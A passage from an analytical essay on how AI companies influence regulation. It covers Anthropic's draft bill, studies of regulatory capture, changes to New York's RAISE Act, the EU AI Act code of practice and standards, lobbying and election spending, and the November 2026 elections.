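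Anthropic may also have wanted a compromise that could pass. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to vote for any bill that didn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. This is a good explanation for why the draft overrode some state laws, but not for why it was weaker than FRONTIER, which already had three Republican sponsors. Purser had called FRONTIER the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases, so a company that mainly wanted a law could have endorsed it. FRONTIER's six sponsors were far short of a majority, but it isn't obvious that taking powers away from a Republican administration would have won over many Republicans.

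The motives were probably mixed. Fear accounts best for the limits on federal power, and commercial interest for the rules on evaluators and state courts. Anthropic's response to particular changes could show which motive matters more:

- **An emergency order with quick review.** A company that feared abuse should accept an immediate suspension that expires within days unless a judge confirms it. A company that mainly wanted to avoid interruptions would still object.
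- **Evaluators assigned by an independent body.** This would give the president no new power over Anthropic, so opposition would point to commercial interest.
- **A stronger bill in the new Congress.** If the October draft was a concession to Republicans, Anthropic should ask for more once Democrats control the House in January.
- **A friendlier president.** If fear was the main motive, the company should become more willing to give the executive branch emergency powers.

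Amodei has promised that one of his top priorities will be getting as much of his five principles as possible into law. Bullock doesn't believe the October draft was an accident, and predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills whatever Amodei writes. Federal lobbying reports are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because they list the bills a company worked on but not which side it took. A public letter from Anthropic on the full text of Trahan's revision would be much better evidence, especially if it listed the amendments the company wanted.

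## How much of what companies want ends up in the rules?

Congress is free to ignore Anthropic's draft. Researchers have mostly studied how companies try to influence the rules, because nobody can observe what officials would have written without the industry's influence.

### Seventeen interviews

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, mostly from American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in American AI policy.

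| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | 15 | Claiming that regulation would cost the United States its race with China |
| **Advocacy** | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| **Academic capture** | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| **Information management** | 9 | Withholding details about training data |
| **Status** | 7 | Suggesting that only people who build AI understand it |
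| **Media capture** | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

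These numbers show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much policy changed because of it. The sample was small and not random, and nobody in it worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no common standard for judging whether a law had moved away from the public interest.

### A hundred news articles

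AI Accountability Lab searched news coverage for signs of corporate influence. It sorted corporate tactics into 27 "mechanisms of capture", including lobbying, political donations and hiring former officials, then read 100 articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

The researchers drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection they had built while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025.

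| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| **Articles** | 25 | 75 |
| **Instances per article** | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| **Articles that mention lobbying** | 40% | 3% |
| **Articles that mention the revolving door** | 24% | 5% |
| **Articles with no mechanism** | None | 11 |

The difference between the columns shows how much the results depend on the choice of articles. Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the researchers' own collection. Reuters may also underreport lobbying, because private meetings rarely make the news.

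The labels required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44, and agreed on none in the remaining 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. Exact agreement is hard with 27 labels, but it is worrying that their choices didn't overlap in about a third of the articles.

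Some of the listed mechanisms don't really count as influence on regulation. One is disregarding existing laws, but a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't changed it. Another is governments repeating the industry's arguments, which officials may do because they find the arguments convincing. AI Accountability Lab says policymakers should treat corporate capture as an emergency, but acknowledges that its results can't show whether the tactics affected regulation.

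Better interviews or more articles wouldn't show what legislators would have done if companies hadn't campaigned. Suppose companies oppose ten clauses of a bill and legislators drop six. Experts and journalists would both describe a successful campaign, but if legislators would have dropped five of the six anyway, the campaign changed only one clause. The campaign could also have achieved more than anyone noticed, if legislators left out other clauses because they expected companies to oppose them. Comparing the bill with bills that companies ignored would help a little, but companies choose which bills to oppose, so the ignored bills would differ in other ways too.

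### What companies tell federal agencies

Public comments are a well-documented form of influence. When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite comments and consider them. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on those companies.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments about AI from 40 federal proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and about four in five of its extractions were correct. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support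 for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

This result doesn't rule out other kinds of influence. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, or give officials information in a private meeting. The study also didn't examine whether agencies believed the evidence. Some of the earlier studies it reviews found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules, but another examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

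### How New York's RAISE Act changed

Particular clauses can be traced through the history of New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

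Legislators had apparently softened the bill before it reached her. An earlier version, published by the New York State Senate, required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers. Mowshowitz went through the version that passed and described neither provision. The earlier version also held a developer responsible for another person's misuse of its model if the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The version that passed did so only if the developer was a substantial factor in the harm and the misuse was foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

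Comparing the wrong versions of the bill can therefore attribute a change to the wrong people. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audit and the whistleblower protections among the provisions that the governor's amendments removed. If legislators had already dropped them, neither Hochul nor anyone who lobbied her was responsible for their removal.

Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace almost the whole bill with the text of California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, then won back some of their provisions.

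| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties apply to** | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Leaves out developers with little revenue |
| **Release at unreasonable risk** | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Weaker |
| **Maximum fine** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weaker |
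| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Stricter |
| **Casualties that define the worst risks** | 100 or more | More than 50 | Stricter |
| **Report on each new model** | Not required | Required | Stricter |
| **Oversight** | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office that can write further rules | Stricter |

More of the rules in this table became stricter than weaker, but the two that became weaker matter most. Without the ban, New York can't use this law to stop a developer from knowingly releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. The lower fines also deter much less. In the earlier example, Anthropic would lose about $12.5 million if it delayed a model to finish a promised test. The original fine for a repeat violation would have deterred it from skipping the test if it thought the chance of punishment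 was above about 42 per cent. The new maximum of $3 million wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain.

The sponsors' gains are mostly improvements on California's law. Companies have three days to report most incidents instead of 15, and the countdown starts as soon as a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. A safety framework must also explain in detail how the developer "handles" various risks, while California's law requires it to explain how the developer "approaches" them. This should make it a little harder to satisfy the law with a document that has little substance. The new office could turn out to be the most valuable gain, because it can require further reports without waiting for the legislature.

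### Who got the changes made?

There is good evidence that the technology industry wanted a weaker law. According to Mowshowitz, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before the vote and reportedly called legislators. The bill passed easily anyway. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the later changes followed pressure from the industry. Gounardes accused technology companies and venture capitalists of "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us".

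Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memo, writing that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a plausible objection to the ban, since developers and officials could easily disagree about what counts as an unreasonable risk. It doesn't explain the lower fines, because the original $10 million figure was as specific as the $1 million that replaced it.

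Hochul may have wanted to match California's law, which would explain most of the changes, including the fines. A governor might want consistent state laws even if nobody lobbied for them. Eight days before she signed the bill, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and she may have thought a law like California's would be easier to defend. She could have had all of these reasons, and the text can't show how much each one mattered.

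Even effective lobbying may not have caused a particular result. In a hypothetical case, 60 out of 100 governors would copy California's law without lobbying, and 80 would copy it with lobbying. If lobbying never puts a governor off, 60 of those 80 would have copied the law anyway, so there is only a 25 per cent chance that lobbying made the difference for any one of the 80. The same reasoning applies whenever a law matches a company's wishes.

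Some of the changes didn't particularly help the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are covered whether the law counts computing costs or revenue. The switch to revenue helps start-ups with billions in funding but very little revenue, and City & State notes that it also leaves some Chinese developers outside the law. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, had more to gain from this change than OpenAI did.

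Companies' influence on one state's law can also carry over to another's. City & State says SB 53 changed significantly at the request of AI developers before it passed. When Hochul borrowed its text, New York got whatever changes those developers had obtained in California, even if none of them asked her for them.

### Europe's code and standards

European officials faced similar pressure over the AI Act. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Mistral got only part of what it wanted. The final Act relieved open-source developers of some paperwork but kept the safety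 duties for the most capable models, including open ones.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote it in several drafts between late 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand organisations and individuals could comment, but the developers also had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting.

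AI Accountability Lab, citing three critics of the code, says that each stage weakened it further, until protections for human rights were optional. The safety duties were weakened less. Developers of the most capable models must still write a safety framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, use outside evaluators. One possible explanation is that companies lobbied harder against the human-rights duties. Another is that the leading developers already had safety frameworks, so they had less reason to object to the safety duties.

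OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act. Meta probably would not have refused a code that gave it everything it wanted. But it also gave up little by refusing, since the code is voluntary and Meta can try to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

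The Act's rules for high-risk systems rely on technical standards written by private standards bodies. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the main committee worked for companies or consultancies. Engineers who build AI systems are useful on such a committee, but they may favour standards that their employers already meet. A count of members can't show whether the engineers' expertise or their employers' interests had more effect on the text.

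The standards were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review, some now start in December 2027 and the rest in August 2028. AI Accountability Lab says the European Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the Act. There is also a practical case for postponing the duties, because companies would otherwise have had to comply before they knew what the standards required. That case would be much weaker if companies had caused the standards to be late. One expert interviewed for the study suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the committees, but nobody else in the study mentioned this.

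### The rules nobody proposed

Comparing drafts can't show whether companies influenced which ideas legislators considered in the first place. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues worried most about this kind of influence. They feared that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies' promises to the White House would "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation".

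Much of what companies want has ended up in the rules. California, New York and the EU now require large developers to have safety frameworks, which the companies had already started to publish voluntarily. Legislators could have begun with licences or strict liability instead. Companies did not have to lobby for frameworks, because these were the most developed idea available when legislators needed one.

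A legislator who has never tested a frontier model may still sensibly start with existing frameworks and improve them, as New York's sponsors tried to do. But starting there makes stricter ideas seem extreme, even when they would be normal in other dangerous industries. This may be AI companies' largest effect on regulation, and it is also the hardest to measure.

### Money on both sides

In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent, and industry employed 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI with industry. These figures show that companies have far better access than their critics. But companies often lobby against each other, so one can't estimate the industry's influence by adding up their spending.

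Election spending also doesn't show how much of what companies want ends up in the rules. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz both support Leading the Future, a fund that opposes state AI rules. Meta set up its own committees. AI Accountability Lab describes pledges of tens of millions of dollars for candidates and policies that suit the industry. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. When two companies back opposing candidates, at least one of those candidates will lose, and the winner may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

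Companies have also lost when most of them wanted roughly the same thing, as when the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws. Legislators can apparently resist a well-funded industry when an issue is simple and gets a lot of attention. The changes to the RAISE Act were more technical, and the governor negotiated them with a few legislators after the public votes. An industry probably has more influence in such negotiations, because fewer people are watching and detailed knowledge is more useful.

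### The November elections

The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate.

The AI funds supported candidates from both parties, so this result was not a simple defeat for the industry. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, and someone who votes against a data centre because it might raise her electricity bill may have no opinion about safety frameworks. Still, the companies' money did not keep voters from thinking about AI, if they had hoped it would.

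Congress has become more interested in regulation since the vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond to AI incidents. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. She may have to go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

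The new majority could still fail to pass a strong law for reasons that have little to do with AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over some of their responsibilities. Senate Democrats also re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. If the FRONTIER Act stalls in 2027, critics will probably blame the companies' lobbying. They may be right, but they would first have to rule out a dispute between committee chairs as the cause.
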